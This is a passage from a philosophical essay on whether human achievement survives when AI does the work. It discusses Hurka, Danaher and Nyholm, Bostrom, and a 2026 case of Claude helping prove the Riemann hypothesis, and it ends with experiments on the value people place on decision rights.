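Thomas Hurka argues in his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas) that good games are valuable because they are difficult. Like Bradford, he thinks difficulty is a large part of what makes something an achievement. But he measures difficulty mainly by complexity and skill, not by effort.

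In his simple model, each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. Suppose a researcher reaches a final goal through two intermediate goals, each of which required two smaller goals. The four smaller goals count for one unit each, the intermediate goals for three each and the final goal for seven. The total is seventeen, compared with seven for the same number of unrelated goals.

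On this model, someone who gets the same result by asking an AI completes one step and reaches one final goal, worth three units together. A researcher who does all the work herself still gets seventeen units, even if the AI was available throughout, because the sum doesn't depend on what anyone else could have done.

Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, loving it for its own sake is also good. Someone who plays chess for the challenge has this additional good, which the farmer with no machine lacks. The AI-made world might be better than the human-made one in this respect, since more people in it would do difficult things because they wanted to.

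John Tasioulas replies in the other half of *Games and the Good* that the main good in games is play itself rather than difficulty. C. Thi Nguyen objects that difficulty is too common to explain what is special about games, since people also find it in other activities, such as winning a just war. Hurka (2022) answers that Nguyen's own account, which stresses the experiences games give players, may explain less of their value than difficulty does. This debate matters less than one might expect for the AI-made world, because a better player elsewhere doesn't make a game less playful, absorbing or difficult.

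### Can games replace work that people need?

Hurka himself thinks games lack a kind of value that other activities can have. If two activities are equally difficult but only one produces a great good, he thinks that one is better in itself as well as in its results. He says we should admire Kasparov, but not as much as Nelson Mandela. He also borrows Parfit's example of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death because of what he did, his life's work was better than if the city had been lost.

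Suits argued that in a utopia where machines met every need, people would spend their time playing games. Hurka points out that they could play at medicine by following all of doctors' current procedures. But if pressing a button also cured the disease, they would lack the value of actually curing people. Bradford's theory could not explain this value. Hurka does not explain it much further, but he counts it as a value alongside difficulty, and the comparison with Mandela makes it hard to dismiss.

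He describes the missing good as "producing intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist". That wording matters when people keep doing work that an AI could do. Suppose a town keeps AI out of its clinic, and a doctor there cures a patient. She did cure him, but the AI would have cured him if the town had let it in.

The actual cure seems to matter more, as the actual rescue did for the lifeguard whose colleague was standing ready. But if the AI is more reliable than the doctor, the patient takes an extra risk so that she can treat him, and letting her do so starts to look like a favour to her.

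Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people may have a duty to leave some activities to machines. If self-driving cars prove safer, he says, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could become true of many other activities. He recommends withdrawing into a life of games, family and friendship while machines do science and relieve suffering.

Danaher acknowledges that this has a downside. He thinks automation powerful enough to end work would also take over discovery and charity, the kind of worthwhile activities people might hope to pursue once freed from bad jobs. In his view, this would break the link between what people do and the good they are trying to bring about. His *Automation and Utopia* (2019) lists five threats to human flourishing, including blocked achievement and the risk that people will become passive recipients of wellbeing instead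 of agents who change things.

John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* considers two responses to AI that outperforms people. In the first, which he calls the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with machines to stay useful. He thinks this would be risky and might draw them back into the working life he wants them to escape. He prefers a Virtual Utopia, in which people retreat into worlds that technology sustains for them. Players know that a game serves no larger purpose, and the skills and friendships they form in it are real, so this life need not resemble Nozick's experience machine.

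Part of his case is about craft. A cabinetmaker who has to make a living may cut corners to keep up with a factory, while one who works for love can do the job properly. But a practical purpose can also improve a craft. A chair has to bear someone's weight, and when people who sit in it complain, the maker learns things that admirers of its joints might not notice.

Critics argue that a society without work would undermine the relationships that make life meaningful (New Statesman, 2019). IAI's *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare* draws on Martin Heidegger to explain why. A hammer makes sense because of nails, the nails because of a shelf, and the shelf because of the person who will use it, so working with tools already involves other people.

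Danaher answers that demanding jobs keep people from their families and friends. Hauskeller adds, in Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?*, that there is no evidence that rich people who never had to work find their lives less meaningful than others do. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many members of the old leisure classes ran estates, commanded regiments or sat in parliament, so other people depended on what they did even though they didn't need wages.

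### When even practice is optional

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which people could play the violin without having to practise. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of fulfilling leisure could deal with it. Under "deep redundancy", people don't need to exercise or study either, because tiny robots keep their bodies fit while they sleep and an AI can write knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

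Karlan, making a different point, imagines a violinist who comes into existence with a virtuoso's abilities three seconds before a concert and plays Paganini flawlessly. He counts this as a real achievement. If he is right, anyone who had the skill installed overnight could achieve as much the next day. It is easier to believe that the performance would be splendid than that the player would have achieved much.

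Bostrom is still optimistic. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he starts with pleasure and rich experiences such as contemplating beauty. He then adds artificial purpose, in which people set themselves goals and rule out shortcuts, as golfers do. For those who find such goals fake, he turns to purposes that other people supply. If Ben's sister wants him to do something himself, and Ben cares about what she wants, no machine can do it for him. Bostrom thinks traditions work in much the same way, since a community that builds robots to perform its rituals has not kept them up.

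The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, treats these proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. He finds some of them gimmicky, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to help. Yudkowsky had a similar objection to the Culture, whose humans fill roles that somebody invented for them.

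But not all such purposes are contrived. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend's wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if an AI had written it. They asked for the speech because they wanted to hear from their friend, not to give her something to do. Bostrom gives a similar example in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. Even if a robot were better at every task of raising a child, replacing the parent would end a relationship that has value of its own.

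Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter could lift in two years, and there would be little left to compete over. Chess programs can beat human players but can't predict with certainty which player will win a game, so the popularity of chess doesn't refute him. His favorite idea in the book is a passing suggestion of zones without utopia, where a climber who falls really dies. He then asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and begs for rescue.

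Hammerton mainly complains that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh what people would gain against what they would lose. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a deep utopia could hardly do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. He might be right about meaning, but people who appreciate a cure would still lack the achievement of having produced it.

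### What is left of achievement

Difficulty, skill and the exercise of human capacities can all survive in an AI-made world. Chess players today reason as hard as players did before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and probably reason better. But people have to turn down shortcuts to keep these goods, and they may also need clubs, teachers and audiences, as the decline of mental arithmetic suggests.

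If AI can do everything better, no human can be the best at anything, but that loss is small. Only one person at a time could ever be the best Go player, and millions of others played without expecting to be. Losing the chance to be first is more serious in science than in games, because a researcher who solves a problem that an AI has already solved learns something without adding to what is known.

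Being needed matters to far more people than being the best or the first. A nurse may never be either, but her patients depend on her, just as other people depend on farmers, plumbers and bus drivers. If an AI can do their jobs better, they can keep their skills, but nobody will need them for the results. People will still need one another when they want a particular person and not just a result. For example, a frightened child in hospital may get her medicine from a machine and still want her father to sit with her.

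## Who gets the credit when AI does the work

Even if nobody in the AI-made world needs human researchers, human engineers spent decades building the AI and often failed along the way. We credit an astronomer, not her telescope, with finding a comet, so perhaps every cure the AI finds is also a human achievement, though an indirect one. The AI-made world would then contain much more human achievement than it seemed to.

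The telescope is an easy case, though, because the astronomer decides where to point it and works out what the smudge in the picture is. The person who ground the lens made the lens but did not find the comet. With the AI's vaccine, it is not clear that any human does what the astronomer does.

### The achievement gap

When a machine causes harm, we usually blame its designers or owners, because they control how it works. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes Andreas Matthias's argument that blaming them no longer seems right when a machine learns from experience and does things nobody programmed it to do. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame a "responsibility gap."

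Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation also creates a gap on the positive side. Work that once allowed people to achieve something still gets done, but people no longer achieve much by it. To judge an achievement, they consider four variables:

- how valuable the output is;
- how much the person contributed to causing it, other than by luck;
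- what the person's commitment cost in effort, time, attention and stress;
- how voluntarily the person acted.

They combine these into an overall judgment, so a low score on one does not necessarily rule out an achievement. Someone forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon has still achieved a lot, and an opera that came easily to Mozart may be just as great an achievement. Unlike Bradford, then, they do not require effort. Costs also have to serve some purpose, so people cannot earn more praise by making a task needlessly hard.

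If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses whatever achievement came with it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in jobs that people share with machines. They think achievement can suffer whether people direct the machine, maintain it or follow its instructions.

### Three jobs in the vaccine laboratory

Suppose Ben directs the AI instead of competing with it. He chooses which part of the virus to target, rejects designs he considers unsafe and decides what the trials must show. The vaccine is just as valuable, he acts voluntarily, and his judgment shapes the result. He sacrifices one year for it rather than twenty, but he can still claim a good deal of credit.

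How much credit Ben can claim depends on what the AI leaves for him to decide. Danaher and Nyholm point out that AlphaGo's strategies surprised its own programmers, and conclude that they were not in any meaningful sense responsible for its particular winning moves. If Ben only types a request and approves the answer, he is like someone who commissions a portrait, in that the work would not exist without him but he did not make it.

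An engineer who maintains the laboratory's computers and robots has a weaker claim to credit for the vaccine. Danaher and Nyholm compare people in her position to a touring musician's road crew, whose work makes the concert possible but is not the performance. She may work hard and lose sleep, but her achievement is keeping the laboratory running. Hardly anything about the vaccine reflects her skill, because she would make the same repairs if the AI were designing shampoo.

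The technicians who manufacture the vaccine to the AI's specification are following orders. Danaher and Nyholm think the output of such work is less valuable because the workers have no chance to be independent or creative, but that reason does not support the conclusion. The doses the technicians make protect children, so their output is extremely valuable. Their lack of influence over the design limits their causal contribution rather than the value of what they make. A technician who mainly wants her work to help people may have lost nothing, while one who wants to use her own judgment has lost a lot.

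As one remedy, Danaher and Nyholm consider treating achievements as belonging to teams. Nobody found the human version of the vaccine alone, since it also needed technicians and engineers. But they warn that talk of teamwork may not convince people with marginal roles, unless their tasks are somehow essential to the result. A further problem is that teamwork can spread an achievement among people but can't supply the part that no person did. In the human version, a laboratory assistant could share in an achievement whose hardest thinking her colleagues did, but in the AI version none of her human colleagues did that thinking.

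### How large is the gap?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard replies that achievement gaps, understood as a kind of responsibility gap, do not exist. A responsibility gap exists only when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible but there is no suitable person. Tigard thinks this mismatch does not arise with achievement. He imagines being grateful for a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend, then learning that the friend's calendar sent it automatically. He would stop thinking that anyone deserved his gratitude. Similarly, once we learn that an AI designed the vaccine with hardly any human help, we stop looking for a person to praise.

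Tigard seems right about praise, and it harms nobody if no one deserves praise for a vaccine. But people who deserve no praise can still have missed the chance to achieve something. A girl with a great talent for the piano who never gets to play one misses out on playing well and on deserving praise for it. Scripter (2024) notes in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that Tigard himself accepts that automation may deprive workers of opportunities to achieve things.

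Scripter accepts the weak version of the thesis, that automation removes some opportunities for achievement at work. But Scripter argues that AI can also make new achievements possible, and that Danaher and Nyholm have therefore not established the strong version, that automation leaves fewer opportunities overall.

Scripter gives the example of an AI that diagnoses cancer. A few specialists at elite hospitals lose their advantage, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can now save patients she would otherwise have lost. He calls this achievement spread. In an achievement swap, a machine takes over one task and people use the time for other difficult and worthwhile tasks. An economist told him that researchers in economics used to spend much of their time on laborious calculations, and that statistical software now lets them spend it on designing models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.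 Cash machines likewise left bank tellers more time to advise customers.

Scripter also considers how far this reply extends by imagining a woman who can cure any illness with a touch. She heals countless people, but so easily that her cures hardly seem like achievements. A company then studies her and gives ordinary people the same power. Scripter grants that this technology might remove achievement from medicine altogether, but he argues that AI will not be like this in the near or medium term, because diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks and the others will still be hard.

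Scripter's reply is reasonable for hospitals in which doctors still do most of the work. But the AI-made world is closer to the one with the healing touch, since its AI finds the cures as well as the diagnoses. Achievement spread and achievement swaps both require that people still have some difficult and valuable part of the job to do. The more of medicine an AI takes over, the weaker Scripter's reply becomes, and people would have to look for the swap in games and other pursuits that nobody needs.

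He also thinks that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their main examples, the Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route set by her scanner. Choosing a route through a warehouse was never much of an achievement. The work is still physically hard, so on Bradford's account it may be as much of an achievement as before. The worker has lost control over her work, because the scanner directs her movements and lets managers track her speed. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap. If managers mistook it for an achievement gap, they might offer a prize for the fastest worker, which would not reduce the surveillance. The vaccine technicians could be in the same position, doing difficult, skilled work but never deciding anything.

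### Credit for the makers

In 2025 the philosopher Daniela Vacek proposed that people can have collective and vicarious achievements when AI does the work. A collective achievement belongs to a group of contributors, while a vicarious achievement belongs to someone because of what another person or thing did. Legal liability can also be vicarious. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car while on duty, the employer usually has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

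Liability is easier to transfer than achievement, however. The car's owner needs someone to pay for the damage, and the employer can pay for it as well as the driver can. A court could likewise make an AI company pay for a defective vaccine, but it could not make it true that the company's shareholders had done something difficult. If a vicarious achievement is only a right to recognition, people in the AI-made world can have any number of them and still lack what Bradford thinks is valuable about achievement, because that requires doing something themselves.

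The AI's developers did accomplish something. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Jumper and his colleagues made one very important advance. The predictions are results of that advance, and people don't count each one as a discovery by Jumper.

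The test of competence in von Kriegstein (2018) helps to explain this. People pass it if they acted as they did because it made success likely. DeepMind's team built AlphaGo to beat the best players, and built it well enough to make that likely. By this test, beating Lee Sedol could be their achievement even if none of the moves was. Similarly, developers who built an AI to cure diseases can claim to have made a machine that finds vaccines, but they have a weaker claim to a particular vaccine against a disease they may never have heard of.

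Someone who carefully sets up ten thousand dominoes deserves credit when the last one falls, so many steps between the developers' work and the result do not by themselves weaken the developers' claim to credit. Their claim weakens as the AI needs less direction, because they then choose and understand less of what happens. Suppose the AI decides for itself which diseases to study and designs a successor, which finds the vaccine. The original developers chose neither the disease nor the method, and they did not build the AI that found the vaccine, so their role begins to resemble that of a teacher who taught a virologist to read.

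Even if the developers deserved full credit for every vaccine, this would not make up for the missing achievements. Suppose 10,000 people spend twenty years building the AI, for a total of 200,000 years of work, while in the human-made world a million people do research for a century, for a total of 100 million. If what matters is how much people use their will and reason, the human-made world has five hundred times as much of what matters. These figures are invented, but the developers' effort stays the same whether their AI finds one vaccine or a thousand. Danaher and Nyholm would count each new vaccine toward the developers' achievement, because they include the value of the output in the achievement. But that value is the protection of children, which we have already counted among the matched goods.

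The AI's makers might also include everyone whose writing trained it. A virologist who published her findings so that others could build on them has some claim to credit for a vaccine that depends on them, as she would if a human researcher had used her work. Someone who reviewed a restaurant online in 2009 has no such claim, because she was not trying to cure anything and her review did not make a cure noticeably more likely. Millions of such texts may together have been essential. If so, people made the AI's raw material without planning to, much as they made the English language, and they may deserve thanks or even payment for it. But they did not achieve the vaccine, any more than Charlie achieved a hole-in-one when a bird dropped his golf ball into the hole.

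Humanity is not organized enough to have achieved the vaccine, but people might still feel that it was a victory for all of them. Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who found that AlphaGo's victory "did not feel like a win for humanity", unlike the conquest of a disease or the first moon landing. Most people who were proud of the moon landing had no part in it, so their lack of involvement cannot explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that AlphaGo's opponent was human. An AI that finds a vaccine has no human opponent, so people might well be proud of what it did. Their pride would be pleasant, but it would not mean that they had done any of the work.

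### The machine's own achievement

If humans cannot claim much of the credit, perhaps the AI can. In *Artificial achievements* (2023), Phillip Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory had the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that it belonged to the system rather than to its designers. The play was the process, the win was the product, and the win was too clear to be an accident. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times.

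As Karlan noted, difficulty in Bradford's sense of effort is harder to find in an AI's work. A program that searches more positions uses more electricity, but this does not show that it is trying harder. If we measured difficulty by how hard a task is for people, AlphaGo's play would count as difficult, but so would a calculator's finding a large square root.

If AlphaGo achieved something, as Kieval claims, he points out that this creates a problem for Bradford, because she bases the value of achievement on distinctively human capacities. On her account, an AI's achievements might be worth nothing. The AI-made world could then contain as many achievements as the human-made world, or more, and be no better for them.

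An achievement doesn't seem worthless just because no human was involved. If aliens struggled for twenty years to cure one of their diseases and succeeded, we would not ordinarily think their success mattered less than ours. A perfectionist can allow for this by holding that reason and will are worth exercising in any being that has them. The value of an AI's achievements would then depend on whether it really has reason and will, or only produces the results that we get by using ours.

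The answer may also depend on whether anything can be good for an AI. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports Christian List's suggestion that AI systems could themselves be responsible for what they do, as organizations can. But a drug company can be responsible for a cure without having a life that goes better because of it. If AI systems are like companies in this respect, we could credit them with vaccines, but they would not gain what Ben would have.

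If AI systems can benefit from achievement, its value moves to them and need not be lost. A person who cares only about the total would see no loss if an AI gained as much from finding the vaccine as the researchers would have. The researchers would still be worse off than if they had found it themselves. Chloe, who wanted human beings to find the vaccine, would have to explain why it matters that the finder was not human. The total could also change. An AI that finds the vaccine without effort may achieve less than the researchers would have, but if it can run as a million copies, they may together achieve far more.

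In a talk titled *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, Sharadin (2023) welcomed the machines' success for another reason, arguing that a boom in artificial achievement should bring a boom in public value. Public value is value that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from enjoying. A proof fits this description well, and so does an unpatented vaccine design. Public value is a good reason to be glad of what AI produces, but if it lies in the proofs and designs themselves, it is already among the matched goods. A researcher's gain from years of using her abilities is not public in this way, since nobody else can use them for her.

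The people who built an AI and the AI itself can both achieve something, as a teacher and her student can. When the student proves a theorem, the teacher has taught well, but the proof is the student's. As an AI becomes more independent, its results belong less to its makers, but the AI does not necessarily gain anything. It might be too independent for its makers to claim the vaccine as their own, yet have no life that could go better or worse. Its makers would still have built a remarkable machine, but nobody would gain what the researchers could have gained by finding the vaccine themselves.

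## Mathematics in 2026 as a real case

In November 2026, something close to the vaccine case happened in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average. The hypothesis says that the primes never stray too far from that prediction. Mathematicians had already shown that hundreds of other results follow if the hypothesis is true, so its proof establishes those results too.

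Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs found the proof valid.

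A version of the proof in ordinary prose would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first said it would be more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. At twenty pages a day, 60,000 pages would take more than eight years to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on computer-checked proofs, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

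### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge says he had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the full-scale problem that resembled that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

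His main example is Claude's suggestion for how long to make a chain of operations in the proof, a choice that decides whether the method works at all. The proof measures the volume of a family of mathematical functions in two ways, one giving an upper limit and the other a lower limit. The same enormous term appears in both and cancels out, which leaves a limit on how far the primes can stray. To get this limit, the proof passes the functions through a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Each extra link strengthens the result but also adds error, so the chain has to be the right length.

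Alpöge can claim some credit on most accounts of shared achievement, since he chose the approach. So can the mathematicians who built the theories the proof relies on. But no human did the thinking that turned a promising idea into a finished proof, and a few days after its release, no human could explain it.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) that the rules come from "a pre-AI era". At that time, the institute did not need to say whether the money was for the answer or for the person who worked it out.

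### An answer without an explanation

The mathematician Terence Tao had described this kind of situation four months earlier, in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay based on that lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, developing theories and training students. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which other people then learned and taught. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems and trust that the other goals were being met. Tao thinks AI could break this connection.

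Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. The Riemann proof took about six weeks to find and a day to verify, but Alpöge released it without an explanation. Tao holds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

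De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make this requirement part of what a proof is. They argue that a proof lets a mathematician check a claim without taking anyone's word for it. She can do that only if she can follow the argument, so a proof has to be something people can share and understand. This is why they put "proof" in quotation marks. Their reason matters more than the word. Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem in the sense that they produced a complete and correct argument for it. One can accept this and still agree that mathematicians wanted to know why the hypothesis is true.

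Mathematicians were already fairly sure that the hypothesis was true. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that people had checked the first 12 trillion relevant cases by computer, and calls the fact that it is true almost the least interesting part. She thinks the code almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody knows where. She calls this the extraction problem.

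These complaints are all about the result, and they would apply equally to an unreadable proof by a human. Some human proofs are nearly unreadable. The classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians completed without AI, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and very few people have ever understood all of it.

The complaints therefore do not count against the AI-made world, where people understand as much mathematics as people in the human-made world do.

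### Can an AI supply the explanation?

People can come to understand a proof after it appears, and they began working to understand this one within days. McBurnett lists several efforts, most of which relied on AI. A team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems to write a 265-page exposition, then produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), written by Anthropic's model Fable 5.2, explains the hypothesis to the general public with interactive pictures and includes a chapter on the proof.

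Mathematicians want explanations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear a talk on the proof.

Tao gives a reason to doubt that AI-written explanations will be enough. AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. He expects this to improve, but warns that a proof can also be too polished. When a human author finds a step hard, the writing usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. If every step reads equally smoothly, the text may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". When he was young, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and learned from them how Bourgain thought.

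This is a good argument against a certain style of writing, but it does not show that a human has to find the proof. Tao learned by struggling to read Bourgain's papers, not by discovering the theorems in them. An AI could mark the difficult steps and describe the approaches that failed. If students then worked hard at the AI's account and came to see why the hypothesis is true, they would have what De Toffoli and Duede ask for.

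### What an explanation would leave out

If somebody published a hundred-page account of the proof that every number theorist could follow, mathematicians would understand the proof, but no human would have found it. Anyone who still regretted this would be regretting the lack of human achievement rather than a lack of understanding.

Tao seems to feel some of this regret too. In an October interview that McBurnett quotes, he says there was "something romantic" about the heroic age of mathematics, when Andrew Wiles could work in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. He welcomes what is now possible but adds that "some things are being lost". Wiles's proof has given mathematicians plenty to understand, but explaining it better would not recreate the seven years he spent working on it.

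Fermat's Last Theorem has since provided a case where the only thing that could be missing was human achievement. Since 2024, Buzzard has led an effort to translate a proof of the theorem into Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents finished such a translation in eleven days. Specialists had understood for decades why the theorem is true, so the explanation wasn't missing, but Buzzard's team could no longer be the first to finish. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, which is again a remark about understanding.

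Alessandro Masullo's case is rather like that of Ben, who worked for ten years before an AI got there first. Masullo had spent more than a decade on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released a 940-page manuscript early because of Anthropic's announcement. About ninety people, working with AI agents, then examined it. McBurnett reports that they traced the whole argument to one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the manuscript does not yet prove anything. Masullo therefore had not nearly finished a proof when Claude ended his chance of being the first to find one.

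Few others seem to have been in his position, and a Scientific American headline from before the proof suggests why: *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Most mathematicians who regret that a human did not find the proof were not looking for it. They are more like Chloe, who wanted a human to make the discovery, though not necessarily herself.

Some of the sadness is about the problem no longer being open, no matter who solved it. Yates compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished. Even Alpöge, the one person who took part in the discovery, writes of losing "a principal guiding light". Both might have felt much the same if Masullo had found the proof.

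But Yates also fears that the other landmark problems will soon be gone, and here AI does make a difference. Pagel counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. For 2026 she counted thirteen, all with AI. A mathematician who misses the chance to solve one famous problem can usually find another, but this becomes harder if AI keeps solving them at that rate.

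### Giving credit for something else

Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about who explains it, checks it and works it into the standard theory. McBurnett reports a bolder version from Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who predict the end of an "ownership culture" in which a theorem brings its author lasting fame. They imagine a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make as much gold as they like. Gold can then no longer serve as currency, and there is little point in fighting over it. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says his views are older than that.)

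This is a sensible answer to the problem of status, because a profession can decide whom to admire, but it is weaker against the complaint about achievement. If finding proofs is valuable only because it earns admiration, mathematicians can earn admiration in another way and lose nothing. But on Bradford's account, Wiles's seven years were valuable because of the effort and reasoning he put into them, and would have been just as valuable if nobody had applauded.

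Tao's proposal offers mathematicians more achievement if explaining and simplifying proofs is difficult, as it surely is for a 60,000-page proof. They would then exchange one kind of hard work for another. But AI has already written much of the exposition of the Riemann proof, so mathematicians may not keep this work for long.

One part of it will, though. An AI can explain a proof to a mathematician, but it cannot understand the proof for her. If she spends a year working out why the Riemann hypothesis is true, she has done something difficult, no matter who found the proof or wrote the textbook. She will not have discovered anything new, but most people who have studied mathematics haven't either.

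### Mathematicians who welcome it

Other mathematicians see little to regret. In March, before the proof, *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) asked whether it would be "all that bad" if AI helped to prove Goldbach's conjecture and settle other great problems. It urged mathematicians to "own" AI instead of fighting it. After the proof, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who helped to check it, called it a human victory, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Alpöge himself feels a sense of loss, but he expects the proof to be the start of something far greater across science.

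Yates is harder to classify, because he thinks AI has overtaken humans at perhaps the most difficult kind of thinking but also defends the result as worth having for its own sake. He tells the story of a student who asked Euclid what he would gain from his lessons. Euclid had a servant give the student three coins, since he had to profit from everything he learned, and threw him out. Yates takes this to mean that mathematical knowledge is valuable in itself. The story fits an AI's theorem well, because the student was there to learn mathematics rather than discover it.

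The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre spoke in a similar spirit on his hundredth birthday in September. In a passage that Etingof and Gerovitch quote, he preferred to describe "the pleasure one finds in watching mathematics move forward". Anyone can feel this pleasure, no matter who makes the progress. But Serre could also look back on a lifetime of his own theorems, which a student starting a doctorate in 2026 cannot do.

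### Jobs, status and the companies

These reactions come from people who chose to write about the proof or speak to reporters in the first two weeks after it appeared. They show that mathematicians can hold either complaint without the other, but not how many hold each or how strongly.

Either complaint is also hard to separate from worries about work. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that aspiring mathematicians fear they won't be needed. The headline of Yates (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, also includes a call to rethink how we reward expertise. A young researcher who says that mathematics has lost its meaning may be thinking partly about her next job. We could learn more by asking mathematicians how they would feel about the proof if their salaries and reputations were secure, but nobody seems to have done so.

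Anger at AI companies also makes this case harder to interpret. Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Huxiu reports that he admitted the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive. Landymore describes mathematicians who are furious that companies take credit for results and leave others to check them. They might have been less angry if a university had released the same unreadable code.

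Mathematicians may also be unusually sensitive to the loss of achievement, because many of them chose their profession for the pleasure of finding proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually easy result to have mixed feelings about. Yates doubts that the proof will change many people's lives, so a mathematician could wish that humans had found it, even decades later, without wishing harm on anyone. A virologist who felt the same about a vaccine would have to consider the children who would go unprotected during the delay.

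## What people give up to act for themselves

Economists test how much people care about acting for themselves by making them pay to do it. This is a stricter test than a mathematician's wish that a human had proved the Riemann hypothesis, because the mathematician gives up nothing by wishing.

People often have a practical reason to keep a decision, which makes it hard to measure how much they value deciding for themselves. A manager who refuses to delegate may simply expect to get better results than her staff would. An experimenter has to find out how much the manager values those results before measuring how much she values making the decision.

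Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired students as principal and agent. Whoever held the right to decide picked a project and chose how much costly effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely. The principal held the right at first. She stated how much effort she would make if she kept it, and the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to give it up. If she cared only about payments, she would set that minimum at the level where keeping the right and giving it up were equally good for her.

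Keeping the decision and delegating it to the agent each amounted to a lottery with known chances and payments. Later, the principal saw the same two lotteries with no decision attached and stated the guaranteed sum each was worth to her. On average, she valued the lottery she had demanded for delegating 16.7 percent more than the one she would have had by keeping the decision. Risk aversion cannot explain the gap, because her valuations of the lotteries already reflect it.

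Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) report in *Decision Rights* that this premium was larger when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were closer. The second finding is surprising if principals were only protecting themselves, since an agent with similar interests is less of a threat.

### Betting on oneself

People may also keep control because they overrate their own ability. To account for this, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, showed participants quiz questions that either they or an anonymous partner would answer, and asked them to estimate the chance that each would be answered correctly. Participants then chose whether to bet on one of their own answers or one of their partner's. Both bets paid the same amount if the answer was right.

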